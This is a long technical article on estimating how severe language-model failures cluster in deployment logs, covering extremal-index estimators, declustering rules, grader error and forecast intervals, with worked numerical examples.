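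OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 66.7% of the checks. It passed every check in 28.7% of tasks, compared with the 13.8% expected if the checks had failed independently, so at least one failure occurred in 71.3% of tasks rather than 86.2%. Tasks with any failures had about 2.6 on average, compared with 2.1 under independence. These failures were ordinary mistakes and far too common for the Poisson approximation, but grouping had the same effect that the clumping formula describes for rare failures.

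Much of this grouping came from differences in difficulty between tasks. The independent figure is close to what you would get if every check had the same 66.7% chance of passing. But some tasks are hard for every model, and several of their checks tend to fail. Lai and colleagues measured the grouping by calculating how many times more likely a second check in a task was to fail, once one had failed, than if failures were independent. For Astra this ratio was 1.47 overall. They then sorted the tasks into thirds by how well other models did on them and recalculated the ratio within each third. If difficulty explained all the grouping, these ratios would be close to 1.

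For Astra, the ratios were 1.42 for the easy tasks, 0.96 for the middle third and 1.01 for the hard tasks. An appendix gives 0.92 for the hard third, but the conclusion is the same. Shared difficulty thus seems to explain nearly all the grouping outside the easy third. Some of the grouping on easy tasks has another source, and Lai and colleagues suggest that the agent sometimes misunderstands the whole task. The size of this effect is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the easy-task ratio runs from 1.12 to 1.85. The ratio is also less informative for hard tasks, because its maximum is lower when most checks fail. If 60% of checks fail, it can't exceed 1.67.

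Claude Opus 5 had higher ratios, 2.10 on easy tasks and 1.37 in the middle third, so the amount of grouping may depend on the model. However, the conditions differed, since Astra could take up to 40 steps per task and Opus 5 only 20.

The independent formula still fails when the correlation comes from shared difficulty, because the checks for a hard task come as a group. A hard task resembles a failure region, and its checks resemble the 20 variants from one user. If someone drew each check at random from the whole pool, hard checks would be just as common, but the independent formula would hold. The tasks also come in sets of ten that share one workspace, so the benchmark may contain larger groups too.

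### A change that affects every query

A shared cause can also make failures arrive together, but no single value of θ describes it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the next update is faulty. A faulty update would raise the failure rate to 1 in 1,000 for as long as it is in use, and otherwise the model never fails. The average failure rate is then 1 in 20,000. Over 10,000 queries, the chance of at least one failure is almost exactly 5%, the chance that the update is faulty. The clumping formula matches this if θ is about 0.10. Over 100,000 queries, the true chance is still 5%, but the formula with the same θ gives 40%.

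A burst differs from a shared cause partly in how long it lasts. In a forecast for a whole year, a ten-minute fault that may recur at any time can count as a clump, but a fault that lasts the whole year can't. Past data may also contain no sign of the longer fault. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial release don't account for changes over time.

### Identifying the pattern in a log

A developer can usually distinguish the three patterns by checking four fields in the log, in this order.

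1. Time: Count the queries between each failure and the next. As *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems* (2026) explains, these gaps follow an exponential distribution when θ is 1, while clustering makes a share of about 1 - θ of them close to zero relative to the average. The average gap in the developer's log should be about 17,000 queries. If each burst fits within 50 queries, 8 of the 11 gaps are 50 queries or shorter, although independence would give each gap only a 0.3% chance of being that short. As a further check, shuffle the log many times and count the short gaps again. Shuffling preserves any resemblance between failing inputs but destroys bursts.

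2. User: Check whether failures close together in time come from the same person, which would suggest retries. On a busy service, thousands of other queries may separate one person's attempts, so gaps in the full log can hide a burst. Measuring the gaps within each user's own queries avoids this.

3. Template: Look for failures that share a prompt template or a subject. If they come from unconnected users at unrelated times, they are similar failing inputs, and each counts separately. If many users paste in the same template within hours of its appearance online, the failures form a burst even though no one retried.

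4. Version: Compare the failure rates of different model versions. A rise across unrelated users and templates straight after an update points to a shared cause. The comparison should use bursts, not single failures. Suppose one version handled a quarter of the developer's queries but had three of the four bursts, containing 10 of the 12 failures. If the 12 failures were independent and the versions equally safe, a result at least this lopsided would have a probability of about 1 in 27,000. For four independent bursts, the probability is about 1 in 20, which is much weaker evidence against the update.

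A log can contain more than one of these patterns. The developer's four bursts might all concern the same chemical, because the model has a failure region there and users who reach it tend to retry. If four unconnected users caused the bursts at unrelated times, they still count as four clumps, and θ is still 1/3.

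## Grouping failures into clumps and estimating the extremal index

The bursts in the developer's log are easy to pick out. Within a burst, the next failure comes at most three queries later, while at least 30,000 queries separate one burst from the next. Real logs are often less clear, and Ferro and Segers (2003), in *Inference for clusters of extreme values*, warn that the choice of declustering rule often has a large effect on estimates about clumps. A developer who tries several rules and keeps the one with the best-looking answer can make a model appear safer than it is. Working through the choices in a fixed order makes this harder:

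1. Fix the grading rule.
2. Choose the unit that can fail: a single output, a conversation or a user's session.
3. Put the units in the order in which the model received the queries.
4. Choose a declustering rule, which decides which failures belong to the same clump.
5. Estimate θ.
6. Vary the rule within reasonable limits and record how far θ moves.

### Grading rule, unit and order

The grading rule comes first because it decides which outputs count as failures to be grouped. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* applied three definitions of failure to the same 9,000 outputs from each of two models. For Gemma 3n E4B, counting only harmful outputs gave a failure rate of 5.4%, and adding failures to refuse raised it to 19.5%. Also counting gibberish left Gemma's rate unchanged but raised GPT-OSS-20B's from 1.7% to 7.8%. Different kinds of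 failure may also cluster differently. If an overloaded server produces gibberish for ten minutes, those outputs form a burst unrelated to what users asked, so counting them changes θ as well as p.

The choice of unit changes θ but need not change the final answer, as long as the developer uses one unit throughout. Suppose sessions in the developer's log average ten queries and each burst falls within one session. The log then has 20,000 sessions, of which four contain a severe failure. Per session, the failure rate is 0.0002, every clump has size 1, and θ is 1. The next 10,000 queries make up about 1,000 sessions, so np is 0.2 and the chance of at least one failure is 18%, the same as before. Combining the θ of 1 for sessions with the failure rate for outputs would give the uncorrected 45% again.

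For an AI agent, the whole task is often the better unit. Lai and colleagues found that 12 of 15 models had fewer tasks with one to three failed checks than expected if checks failed independently, and more tasks with none or at least four. If one failed check is enough to spoil a task, a θ calculated from single checks mainly reflects how finely the tester divided the task. A unit can also be too large. A session that stays open for a month may contain two unrelated bursts of failures, which would count as one failure.

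The log should list queries in the order the model received them. Test programs that run many queries in parallel often save results as they finish, or sort them by prompt. Sorting by prompt can place failures from different days next to each other and create clumps that never occurred in the stream.

### What each grouping rule gets wrong

A developer can group failures by the gap between them, the user, the prompt template, the similarity of the prompts, or the diagnosed cause. Each rule produces different grouping errors. To measure prompt similarity, a program turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

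| Grouping rule | What it can wrongly merge | What it can wrongly split |
|---|---|---|
| Time gap | Failures of unconnected users that happen to fall close together | One user's retries, when other people's queries come between them |
| User | One person's unrelated failures months apart, or several people behind one network address | A copied prompt that many users paste in on the same day |
| Prompt template | Independent uses of an old jailbreak over many months | One user's retries with a reworded request |
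| Embedding similarity | Questions about one subject from unconnected users | One conversation that changes subject or language |
| Diagnosed cause | All failures that come from the same weakness in the model | One burst whose failures receive different diagnoses |

The time-gap rule needs a run length, r, the number of consecutive failure-free queries that end a clump. *A lightweight framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles* (2026) uses this rule for heavy rain and fixes the run length beforehand from what is known about the process. For a chat log, that means knowing how long people keep retrying. The run length must also be much shorter than the average distance between unrelated failures. The chance that 50 queries contain an unrelated failure is only 0.3% at the developer's failure rate, but 27% at a failure rate of 0.63%. At that higher rate, the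 rule would find clumps even in a random log.

In WildChat, 211 users sent the same jailbreak prompt. Their failures could form up to 211 clumps if the developer groups by user, but only one if the developer groups by template. Grouping by user is more accurate if they sent the prompt at unrelated times over many months, and grouping by template is more accurate if they all sent it within two days.

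Similar prompts tend to fail alike, which is a reason to group them by embedding similarity. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested this on AIRBench, a set of 5,694 harmful requests. They drew five outputs per prompt from Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, then 150 fresh outputs per prompt in a separate run. To predict which prompts with no failures in the first run would fail in the second, they ranked these prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed. For Qwen, 39% of the top tenth failed in the second run, compared with 16% of all ranked prompts. For Gemma, the figures were 6.4% and 3.8%.

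This is good evidence that failure regions exist, and a tester can use it to decide where to look next. But failures from unconnected users still count separately, even if they look alike. Similarity is more useful for the narrower task of recognising that a user's fifth request is a reworded version of the first.

A diagnosed cause is usually too broad to define a clump. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of harmful incidents involving deployed language models, attributes 76% of them to flaws in the model, 15% to intentional abuse and 9% to technical flaws. Grouping by these labels would put about three-quarters of the incidents into one clump, although they happened at different times in different products. A diagnosis such as "the output filter was down from 14:00 to 14:20" can define a clump because it includes start and end times.

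For most deployment logs, a sensible rule is to put two failures in the same clump if they share a user or a template and occur within, say, an hour of each other. Requiring a shared user or template keeps unconnected failures apart, and the time limit keeps clumps short compared with the forecast period, as the clumping formula requires. If the rule links failure A to B and B to C, all three join the same clump, so a template that stays popular for a year could produce one clump that lasts all year. To avoid this, the developer can set a maximum clump length or treat the popular template as a change in the stream.

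### Runs and blocks

Once the developer has grouped the failures, the simplest estimate of θ is the number of clumps divided by the number of failures. The runs estimator does this with the time-gap rule. Ferreira (2018), in *Heuristic tools for the estimation of the extremal index*, gives its formula alongside those of its main competitors. If F is the number of failures in the log,

θ_runs = (number of failures with no other failure in the next r queries) / F.

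The numerator counts the last failure of each clump. The gaps between the developer's 12 failures are 1, 2, 1, 40,000, 1, 1, 75,000, 3, 1, 30,000 and 2 queries. For any r from 3 to 29,999, three failures come before a long gap and the final failure ends the fourth clump, so the estimate of θ is 4/12, or 0.33. Setting r to 2 splits the third burst at its gap of three queries and gives 5/12, while setting it to 30,000 merges the last two bursts and gives 3/12. The estimate stays the same over a wide range of r, which is a good sign that the bursts are separate.

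A stable θ doesn't explain why failures clump. *Statistical Inference for Extremes of Stationary Processes*, a set of lecture notes, applies the runs estimator to squared daily returns on the FTSE 100 share index. There are 429 extreme values in 134 clumps, so θ is 0.31. Dividing each return by the typical size of the returns around it raises θ to about 1, which shows that the extreme days came together because some periods were turbulent. Failures in a log can clump for the same reason if hostile traffic is heavier in some weeks than in others. The developer can check by estimating θ separately for the busy and quiet weeks.

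The blocks estimator cuts the log into k equal blocks of b queries and treats every block with a failure as one clump. If B blocks contain at least one failure,

θ_blocks = B / F.

The block length b must be much longer than a burst, or boundaries will often cut bursts in two, and short enough that two bursts rarely share a block. With 20 blocks of 10,000 queries and one burst in each of four blocks, the developer again gets 0.33. Ferreira also gives a variant by Smith and Weissman that allows for blocks with more than one clump:

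θ = log(1 - B/k) / (b × log(1 - F/N)).

Here the variant gives log(0.8)/(10,000 × log(0.99994)), or 0.37. The clumping formula then gives a 20% chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 queries, which equals the share of blocks that had one. With blocks of 1,000 queries, the variant gives 0.34, since two bursts are then very unlikely to share a block. Blocks of 50,000 would be too long because all four blocks might contain a burst, and the variant would then require the logarithm of zero.

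The result can also depend on where the first block begins. Robert, Segers and Ferro (2009), in *A sliding blocks estimator for the extremal index*, avoid this by using every window of b consecutive queries, which gives 190,001 overlapping windows for the developer's log instead of 20 separate blocks. They prove that the sliding version is at least as precise as the separate-block version in large samples. For a log like the developer's, their formulas give a standard error only about 12% lower, because the overlapping windows still contain the same four bursts.

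### Intervals and K-gaps

Two other estimators work directly from the gaps. Let T_1, ..., T_L be the gaps between successive failures, so that L is F - 1, or 11 in the developer's log. Multiply each gap by the failure rate p, so that the average scaled gap is about 1. Ferro and Segers proved that, as failures become rarer, a scaled gap approaches a mixture of two cases:

- With probability 1 - θ, the next failure belongs to the same clump and the scaled gap is 0.
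- With probability θ, the next failure starts a new clump and the scaled gap follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/θ.

The mean of this mixture is θ × 1/θ = 1. An exponential variable with mean 1/θ has a mean square of 2/θ², so the mean square of the mixture is θ × 2/θ² = 2/θ. Dividing twice the squared mean by the mean square therefore gives θ. The failure rate cancels, so the calculation can use the unscaled gaps:

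θ ≈ 2 × (mean gap)² / (mean squared gap).

The intervals estimator of Ferro and Segers adds a small correction, because real gaps within a clump are at least 1, not 0. If at least one gap is longer than 2,

θ_intervals = 2 × (Σ(T_i - 1))² / (L × Σ(T_i - 1)(T_i - 2)).

If no gap is longer than 2, the formula uses T_i in place of T_i - 1 and T_i² in place of the product. In both cases, the estimator caps the result at 1. The cap matters when failures occur at regular intervals, such as those from a faulty script that runs once a day, because the uncapped formula then gives about 2.

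The developer doesn't have to choose a run length or a block length. For the example log, Σ(T_i - 1) is 145,001 and Σ(T_i - 1)(T_i - 2) is about 8.125 billion, so

θ_intervals = 2 × 145,001² / (11 × 8.125 billion) = 0.47.

*xindex* (Ferro and Coelho, 2005), a program for this estimator, returns 1 when the data contain fewer than two extreme values. A developer whose log has a single failure would therefore get θ = 1 by default, which is not evidence about clumping.

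Süveges and Davison (2010), in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, deal with short gaps differently. They choose a whole number K and replace each gap by its K-gap,

S_i = max(T_i - K, 0),

so any gap of K or less counts as exactly zero. Let N_C be the number of K-gaps above zero. Under the same mixture, a zero has probability 1 - θ, and a scaled K-gap of s has density θ × θ exp(-θs). If the gaps are independent, the log likelihood, which measures how well each value of θ fits the data, is

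(L - N_C) log(1 - θ) + 2 N_C log θ - θ p ΣS_i.

The K-gaps estimate is the θ that makes this largest. Markovich and Rodionov (2020), in *Threshold selection for extremal index estimation*, write it in closed form. With a = L - N_C, b = 2N_C and c = p ΣS_i,

θ_K = ½ × [(a + b)/c + 1 - √(((a + b)/c + 1)² - 4b/c)].

For K = 3, only the three long gaps stay above zero, so a is 8, b (which is not the block length) is 6 and c is about 8.7, which gives θ = 0.30. With K = 2, the gap of three queries also counts as a gap between clumps, and the estimate rises to 0.39. With K = 1 it is 0.58, and with K = 0 it is 1, because no gap is zero. Ferreira (2023) explains in *Clustering of extreme values* that too small a K treats pauses within a clump as gaps between clumps, and too large a K does the reverse. In the developer's log, the estimate stays at 0.30 for every K from 3 to 1,000.

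The table shows what these choices do to the developer's forecast, with the expected number of failures fixed at 0.6.

| Estimator | Setting | θ | Chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | r = 1 | 0.58 | 30% |
| Runs | r = 2 | 0.42 | 22% |
| Runs | r from 3 to 29,999 | 0.33 | 18% |
| Runs | r = 30,000 | 0.25 | 14% |
| Blocks, Smith and Weissman's variant | b = 10,000 | 0.37 | 20% |
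| Intervals | none | 0.47 | 25% |
| K-gaps | K = 2 | 0.39 | 21% |
| K-gaps | K from 3 to 1,000 | 0.30 | 16% |

### Why three long gaps cannot settle the difference

The runs estimator gives 0.33 and the intervals estimator gives 0.47, even though the bursts in this log are very clear. They differ because of the three long gaps of 40,000, 75,000 and 30,000. The runs estimator uses only the fact that these gaps are long, while the intervals estimator also depends on how unequal they are. It assumes that long gaps follow an exponential distribution, whose mean square is twice its squared mean. These gaps are more even than that, with a mean square only about 1.16 times the squared mean. Because the mean square is in the denominator of the formula, the smaller value makes θ higher.

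With eight very short gaps and three long ones, the intervals estimator can give anything from about 0.18, when one long gap is much longer than the other two, to about 0.55, when all three are equal. The estimate can vary this much even if the bursts stay the same. If the three long gaps were independent draws from one exponential distribution, they would be even enough by chance to give an estimate of 0.47 or more about 19% of the time.

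Using the estimate of 0.47 to group the failures gives odd clumps. Markovich and Rodionov describe Ferro and Segers's method, which rounds θL down to a whole number and treats that many of the largest gaps as boundaries between clumps. Here θL is 5.2, so there are five boundaries. Three are the long gaps, the fourth is the gap of three queries, and the fifth has to be one of the two gaps of two queries. If the log shows one user retrying a single request throughout each burst, the last two boundaries make no sense. A developer may still get them by default, because the texmex package for the statistics language R uses this method unless the user supplies a run length, according to R Documentation's *Extremal index estimation and automatic declustering*.

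Eleven gaps are too few to establish that 0.33 is right. The usual 95% range contains every θ whose log likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. For the K-gaps likelihood with K = 3, it runs from about 0.13 to 0.54, and both estimates are well inside it. The range also depends on a large-sample approximation that is doubtful for so few failures. A better estimate of how much clump sizes vary might help, but Robert and colleagues point out that this is also hard to estimate, because clumps are rare and it is uncertain how to group the failures.

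No estimator is consistently the most accurate in simulations either. *An efficient semiparametric maxima estimator of the extremal index* (2015) reports that K-gaps outperforms the intervals estimator if K is well chosen. Süveges and Davison found that a K of 5 or less led to substantial overestimates for one sequence with a true θ of 0.25. In Ferreira's 2023 simulations, where the settings were chosen automatically, the intervals estimator averaged 0.50 and the runs estimator 0.43 for a sequence with a true θ of 0.5. For another sequence, with a true θ of 0.75, they averaged 0.996 and 0.82 respectively.

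Süveges and Davison also give a test of whether a given K fits the data. It compares two measures of the information in the likelihood, which should agree if the mixture describes the gaps well. They found the test's approximation good with at least 80 exceedances. With fewer, the test often misses a poor fit. The 2026 review *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* cites the same minimum of 80 for an automatic method that uses this test to choose K. At the developer's failure rate, 80 failures would take about 1.3 million queries.

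With only 12 failures, the developer has to rely on other information. If the user and template fields confirm that each burst came from one person's retries, four clumps is the best count and 0.33 is the best estimate of θ. The developer should still report that other reasonable methods give values of θ from 0.30 to 0.47, which correspond to chances from 16% to 25%. These ranges reflect only the choice of method, and the uncertainty from having seen just four clumps is larger.

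### One model, several values of θ

θ describes how failures arrive, so it depends on the query stream as well as the model. The AIRBench study illustrates this because its two runs used the same models and prompts and differed only in how many outputs Broadwater and Broadwater drew per prompt. They don't estimate θ, so the last two columns of the table are calculated here from their counts, with all failures on one prompt treated as one clump.

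| Model | Outputs per prompt | Failure rate | Prompts that failed | Failures per failing prompt | Apparent θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 5 | 0.63% | 84 | 2.1 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 150 | 0.63% | 290 | 18.6 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | 7.50% | 771 | 2.8 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 150 | 7.54% | 1,554 | 41.4 | 0.02 |

Gemma produced five outputs for each of 5,694 prompts, or 28,470 in total. About 179 of these (0.63%) were failures, and they came from 84 prompts. The longer run had 854,100 outputs and about 5,380 failures from 290 prompts. The failure rate stayed the same, but the apparent θ fell from 0.47 to 0.05 because the number of failures grew 30-fold while the number of failing prompts grew only about 3.5-fold.

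The reason is the same as for a user who sends 20 variants of one request. Extra attempts add failures, but each prompt contributes at most one clump. If each prompt had only one output, every clump would have size 1 and θ would be 1.

A developer who took the 0.05 as a property of Gemma could seriously underestimate the risk. Suppose 100 unconnected users each send one randomly chosen AIRBench prompt. The expected number of failures is 0.63, θ is 1, and the chance of at least one failure is 47%. With θ = 0.05, the formula would give 3%.

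The estimate also depends on which prompts count as related. AIRBench sorts its prompts under 314 labels for intent and category. If the developer treated all failures under one label as a single clump, there could be at most 314 clumps, and Qwen's θ in the longer run would drop from 0.02 to 0.005 or less. That grouping would suit a stream in which each user works through every prompt under one label, but in a stream of separate users it would merge unrelated failures.

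### How grading errors change the count

All of these estimates assume that the grades are correct. The AIRBench study used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. One of the two authors scored 200 of the outputs without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. The judge flagged 90 outputs as failures, and the author disagreed about 17 of those. The author found 96 failures, 23 of which the judge had missed. Of the 100 outputs that the judge had labelled as safe and coherent, the author counted 19 as failures.

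The effect of a wrong flag depends on where it falls. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless output in 50,000, at random. That adds four false failures to the developer's 200,000 queries. They will almost certainly fall far from the real bursts and from each other, so each becomes a clump of size 1. The number of failures rises by a third, from 12 to 16, but the number of clumps doubles from four to eight. The estimated θ rises to 0.5, and the estimated chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 queries rises from 18% to 33%.

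Suppose the grader wrongly flags every refusal that mentions bombs, like one of the graders that Wan and colleagues tested, and one student gets ten such refusals in a row while asking about the Second World War. The log gains ten false failures but only one false clump. With 22 failures in five clumps, θ falls to 0.23, while the chance of a failure rises only to 22%. A false burst can change θ a lot but the forecast fairly little. But if many unconnected users get such refusals, the same flaw produces a false clump for each of them.

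The judge's 17 wrong flags in the AIRBench study look systematic. It had labelled all 17 outputs as failures to refuse, whereas the human agreed with all 12 of its "harmful" labels. A developer could drop the failure-to-refuse label from the grading rule, but would then miss the 60 outputs with that label that the human did count as failures. Sending every output with that label to a human reviewer would keep the real failures.

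Missed failures distort the clump count less if they are scattered. Suppose a grader misses each real failure with probability 24%, the rate in the AIRBench check, and independently of the others. It would find about nine of the developer's 12 failures on average. It would miss a burst entirely only if it missed every failure in it, which has a probability of 5.8% for a burst of two and 0.3% for a burst of four. On average it would detect 3.9 of the four clumps. It would, however, miss 24% of failures that occur alone. A missed failure in the middle of a burst can also split the burst in two if the run length is only two or three queries, which is a reason to choose a longer run length.

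Checking clumps by hand takes little time when there are few of them. A reviewer should read every clump of size 1, since scattered false flags usually form clumps of this size, and at least one output from each larger clump. It also helps to read the unflagged outputs just before and after each failure, because missed failures are more likely there than elsewhere in the log. These checks won't find a clump that the grader missed completely. If the grader can't recognise harmful instructions in Turkish, for instance, every Turkish clump is missing from the count, and only a check of unflagged Turkish outputs would reveal this.

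## Turning clump counts into a probability and checking it

Once the developer has grouped the failures, the forecast needs only the number of clumps and the length of the log. For a log of N queries with F failures in M clumps, p is F/N and θ is M/F, so the number of failures cancels from the clump rate:

θp = (M/F) × (F/N) = M/N.

If the next n queries resemble the logged ones,

P(at least one) ≈ 1 - exp(-nM/N).

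With four clumps in 200,000 queries and n = 10,000, this again gives 18%.

Statisticians who study extreme weather use the same shortcut. *A lightweight framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles* groups days of heavy rain into clusters, then estimates the probability of an event from the number of clusters rather than the number of exceedances. The texmex package's code, as reproduced on R Documentation, also divides the number of clusters by the length of the series. F cancels in the same way with the simple blocks estimator, one of several that *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) reviews.

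F doesn't cancel when θ comes from the intervals or K-gaps estimator, because both calculate θ from the gaps between failures. The intervals estimate of 0.47, which gave a forecast of 25%, implies 5.6 clumps in a log that visibly has four.

Fawcett and Walshaw (2012) object that declustering, which keeps one value per cluster, wastes data. In their simulations, using every exceedance with a suitable estimate of θ gave more accurate and precise estimates of return levels, such as the height of a sea surge that occurs once in a very long period. Their method uses the height of each exceedance. A grade of "harmful" or "not harmful" has no height, so the developer loses nothing by counting clumps. Their approach might be worthwhile if the grader gave severity scores, for example to forecast failures worse than any in the log.

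### When θ needs its own estimate

The developer has to estimate θ separately when the failure rate and the grouping come from different data. Suppose the 12 failures came from a random sample of 200,000 queries out of 100 million. The developer can estimate p from this sample but not θ, because random sampling separates nearly all the failures from their neighbours. If an unbroken log from the same service has 12 failures in four bursts, the developer can use it to estimate θ as 4/12 = 1/3, and the forecast is again 18%.

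This forecast can be more precise than one from a single log. Almost all of the 12 sampled failures come from different bursts, so they are close to independent, and the standard error of p is about 29% of its value. The four burst sizes suggest a standard error of about 14% for θ. The combined standard error is about 32%, compared with 50% for a clump rate estimated from four clumps. This gives a rough 95% range of 10% to 31% for the forecast. However, the 14% is itself uncertain because it comes from only four burst sizes, and both sources must describe the same stream.

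Sometimes the number of failures isn't reported. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which four of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The missing number doesn't matter if a tester draws 100 similar prompts and samples five responses to each. The chance that at least one prompt fails is then about 71%, because 4/328 is already a rate of clumps. But if 100 users each send one such prompt and get one response, the chance of at least one harmful response depends on the missing number. It is about 22% if each failing prompt produced one harmful response in the test, and 71% if each produced five.

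### How much four clumps can establish

The 18% estimate does not account for uncertainty in the clump rate. An exact Poisson interval is a standard way to show this uncertainty, giving the range of expected counts reasonably compatible with the observed one. The 95% interval runs from 1.09 expected clumps per 200,000 queries, at which a log would have four or more only 2.5% of the time, to 10.24, at which it would have four or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Scaled to 10,000 queries, the interval is 0.054 to 0.51 expected clumps, which gives a 5% to 40% chance of at least one failure.

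If the developer treated the 12 failures as independent, the same method would give 45%, with an interval from 27% to 65%. This interval is also too narrow. Its upper limit, measured in expected events, is 3.4 times its lower limit, compared with 9.4 times for the interval based on four clumps. More data would narrow the clump-based interval, but slowly. A log of 2 million queries with 40 clumps would give an interval from 13% to 24%.

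A developer who needs a single number for a decision can average the forecast over the plausible clump rates. Bayesian statistics does this by starting with a prior, a distribution that describes what one believes about the rate before seeing the log. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which for a Poisson rate r has a density proportional to 1/√r. It has the convenient property that the conclusions don't depend on whether one works with the rate itself or with, say, its logarithm. After M clumps in N queries, the density becomes proportional to

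r^(M - 1/2) × exp(-Nr).

For any given r, the chance of no clump in the next n queries is exp(-nr). Averaging this over the density above and subtracting from 1 gives

P(at least one) = 1 - (N/(N + n))^(M + 1/2).

For the developer's log this is 1 - (200,000/210,000)^4.5, or about 20%. The prior adds half a clump to the count. A uniform prior would add a whole clump and give 22%, so the choice of prior makes little difference here. In a log without failures, however, the estimate would come entirely from the prior. The same calculation gives the chance a 95% range of 7% to 38%, which is close to the exact interval.

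The averaged forecast is higher than the simple one for short periods and lower for long ones, and with this log the two are equal at about 52,000 queries. Over the next 100,000 queries, the simple formula gives 86% and the averaged one 84%, because the averaged forecast allows for the possibility that the four logged clumps were bad luck and the true rate is much lower.

### Resampling the log

The bootstrap measures uncertainty by drawing many artificial data sets from the real one, with replacement, and recalculating the estimate each time. Drawing single queries would break up the bursts, so the developer should draw whole groups. VUMC's *Applied Nonparametric Bootstrap with Hierarchical and Correlated Data* gives the example of patients in hospitals, where the cluster bootstrap draws hospitals with replacement but does not resample the patients within them. *evalci* (2026), a software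 library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters when a test includes several outputs per question.

Resampling only the burst sizes can make a forecast look too precise, because it provides no information about how often bursts occur. Suppose the developer draws four bursts with replacement from the bursts of 4, 3, 3 and 2 failures. The total number of failures then ranges from 8 to 16, and θ from 0.5 to 0.25. If the developer changes θ but keeps the failure rate at 6 per 100,000, the 95% range for the forecast is 15% to 23%. But the failure rate should change with the number of failures. When it does, every resampled log has four bursts in 200,000 queries and gives the same forecast, 18%.

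The texmex function for this purpose also draws the gaps between clumps. The developer's three long gaps are 40,000, 75,000 and 30,000 queries. Three draws from these total between 90,000 and 225,000 queries, and dividing three by the total gives forecasts from 12% to 28%. That range is still narrower than the exact interval, partly because the three gaps happen to be fairly even and a resample can't contain a gap longer than 75,000.

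Resampling sessions works better. If the log has 20,000 sessions and each burst falls within one of them, 95% of resamples have between one and eight sessions with a failure, which gives forecasts from 5% to 33%. The lower end matches that of the exact interval, but the upper end is somewhat too low. With so few clumps, the exact interval is simpler and safer. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* similarly describes bootstrapping as unnecessary for ordinary test scores unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. A log that oversamples certain users, for instance, might justify it.

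### Different groupings

All these ranges assume that the 12 failures form four clumps. The table shows the forecast under other groupings.

| Clumps | What could lead to this count | Estimate | 95% interval | Averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The first two bursts share one template, and the last two share another | 10% | 1% to 30% | 11% |
| 4 | Each burst is one user's retries | 18% | 5% to 40% | 20% |
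| 8 | The failures come from eight unconnected users | 33% | 16% to 55% | 34% |
| 12 | Every failure comes from a different, unconnected user | 45% | 27% to 65% | 46% |

With twelve clumps, the estimate is the same as for independent failures. The estimate more than triples as the number of clumps rises from two to eight, and no confidence interval for a single grouping includes that uncertainty. The developer should therefore report both a confidence interval and the range of estimates across groupings, for example: "The estimate is 18%. If the log has four clumps, the 95% interval is 5% to 40%. Other groupings we consider possible give estimates from 10% to 33%."

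One could instead weight the groupings by how plausible they seem. With a weight of 70% on four clumps and 15% each on two and eight, the average forecast is 21%. This is a reasonable number to use in a decision, but on its own it doesn't show how much the forecast varies between groupings, and the weights are subjective.

### Comparing the forecast with blocks of the log

The developer can check the forecast by cutting the log into blocks as long as the forecast period and counting how many contain at least one failure. In this log, 4 of the 20 blocks of 10,000 queries do. The expected count is the number of blocks times the forecast probability, which is about 9 (20 × 45%) if failures are independent and about 3.6 (20 × 18%) if they clump.

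This is strong evidence against independence. If 12 failures fell at random into 20 blocks, they would occupy four or fewer about once in 57,000 logs. The result also doesn't depend much on the length of the blocks:

| Block length | Number of blocks | Blocks with a failure if failures are independent | Blocks with a failure if there are four clumps | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
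| 5,000 | 40 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 4 |

Longer blocks make the two predictions more alike, so they distinguish less well between them.

The blocks also help to choose between groupings. Eight independent clumps would occupy four or fewer of the 20 blocks less than 1% of the time. Even if eight unconnected users caused these failures, something must have brought the failures together, such as a prompt the users had all just seen, so four clumps is still the better count. A shared template is not enough reason to merge distant bursts into two clumps. That grouping predicts only 1.9 blocks with a failure, and its clumps would last 40,000 and 30,000 queries, several times as long as the forecast period. The clumping formula doesn't work for clumps that long.

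The agreement between 3.6 and 4 is much weaker evidence for the clumping forecast than it appears, because the developer counted four bursts and then checked that they occupy about four blocks. Four clumps placed at random would all fall in different blocks 73% of the time, whatever the true clump rate. They would fall in only one or two blocks less than 2% of the time, so the check could have shown that the bursts themselves bunch together, but not that the log came from an unusually quiet period.

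### Testing on a later period

A later period is a better test because the forecast did not use its failures. The developer should finalize the grading rule, the grouping rule and the forecast before looking at the new data.

A partial version of this test needs no new data. The first half of the log has seven failures in two bursts. From these counts, clumping predicts that 1.8 of the ten blocks in the second half will have a failure, and independence predicts 5.0. The actual number is two. This is somewhat better evidence than the check on the whole log, although the developer had already seen all 12 failures when choosing the grouping rule.

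One new period of 10,000 queries would provide little evidence about which forecast is better. The chance of no failure is 82% under clumping and 55% under independence, so a period without failures would be only 1.5 times as likely under clumping. Twenty new periods would be more useful. If four of them had at least one failure, that result would be about 16 times as likely under clumping as under independence.

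Even 20 periods would test the clump rate only loosely. After four clumps in 200,000 queries, the averaged forecast gives a 96% probability of ten or fewer clumps in the next 200,000. A developer who sees nine should suspect that the rate has risen, but can't rule out chance. Comparing the two periods also won't reveal a rare fault that occurs in neither.

### Other methods for grouped data

Researchers who test language models already use several methods for grouped data. Most of these methods measure how precisely the data determine an average, such as the failure rate, whereas the clumping formula estimates the chance of at least one severe failure.

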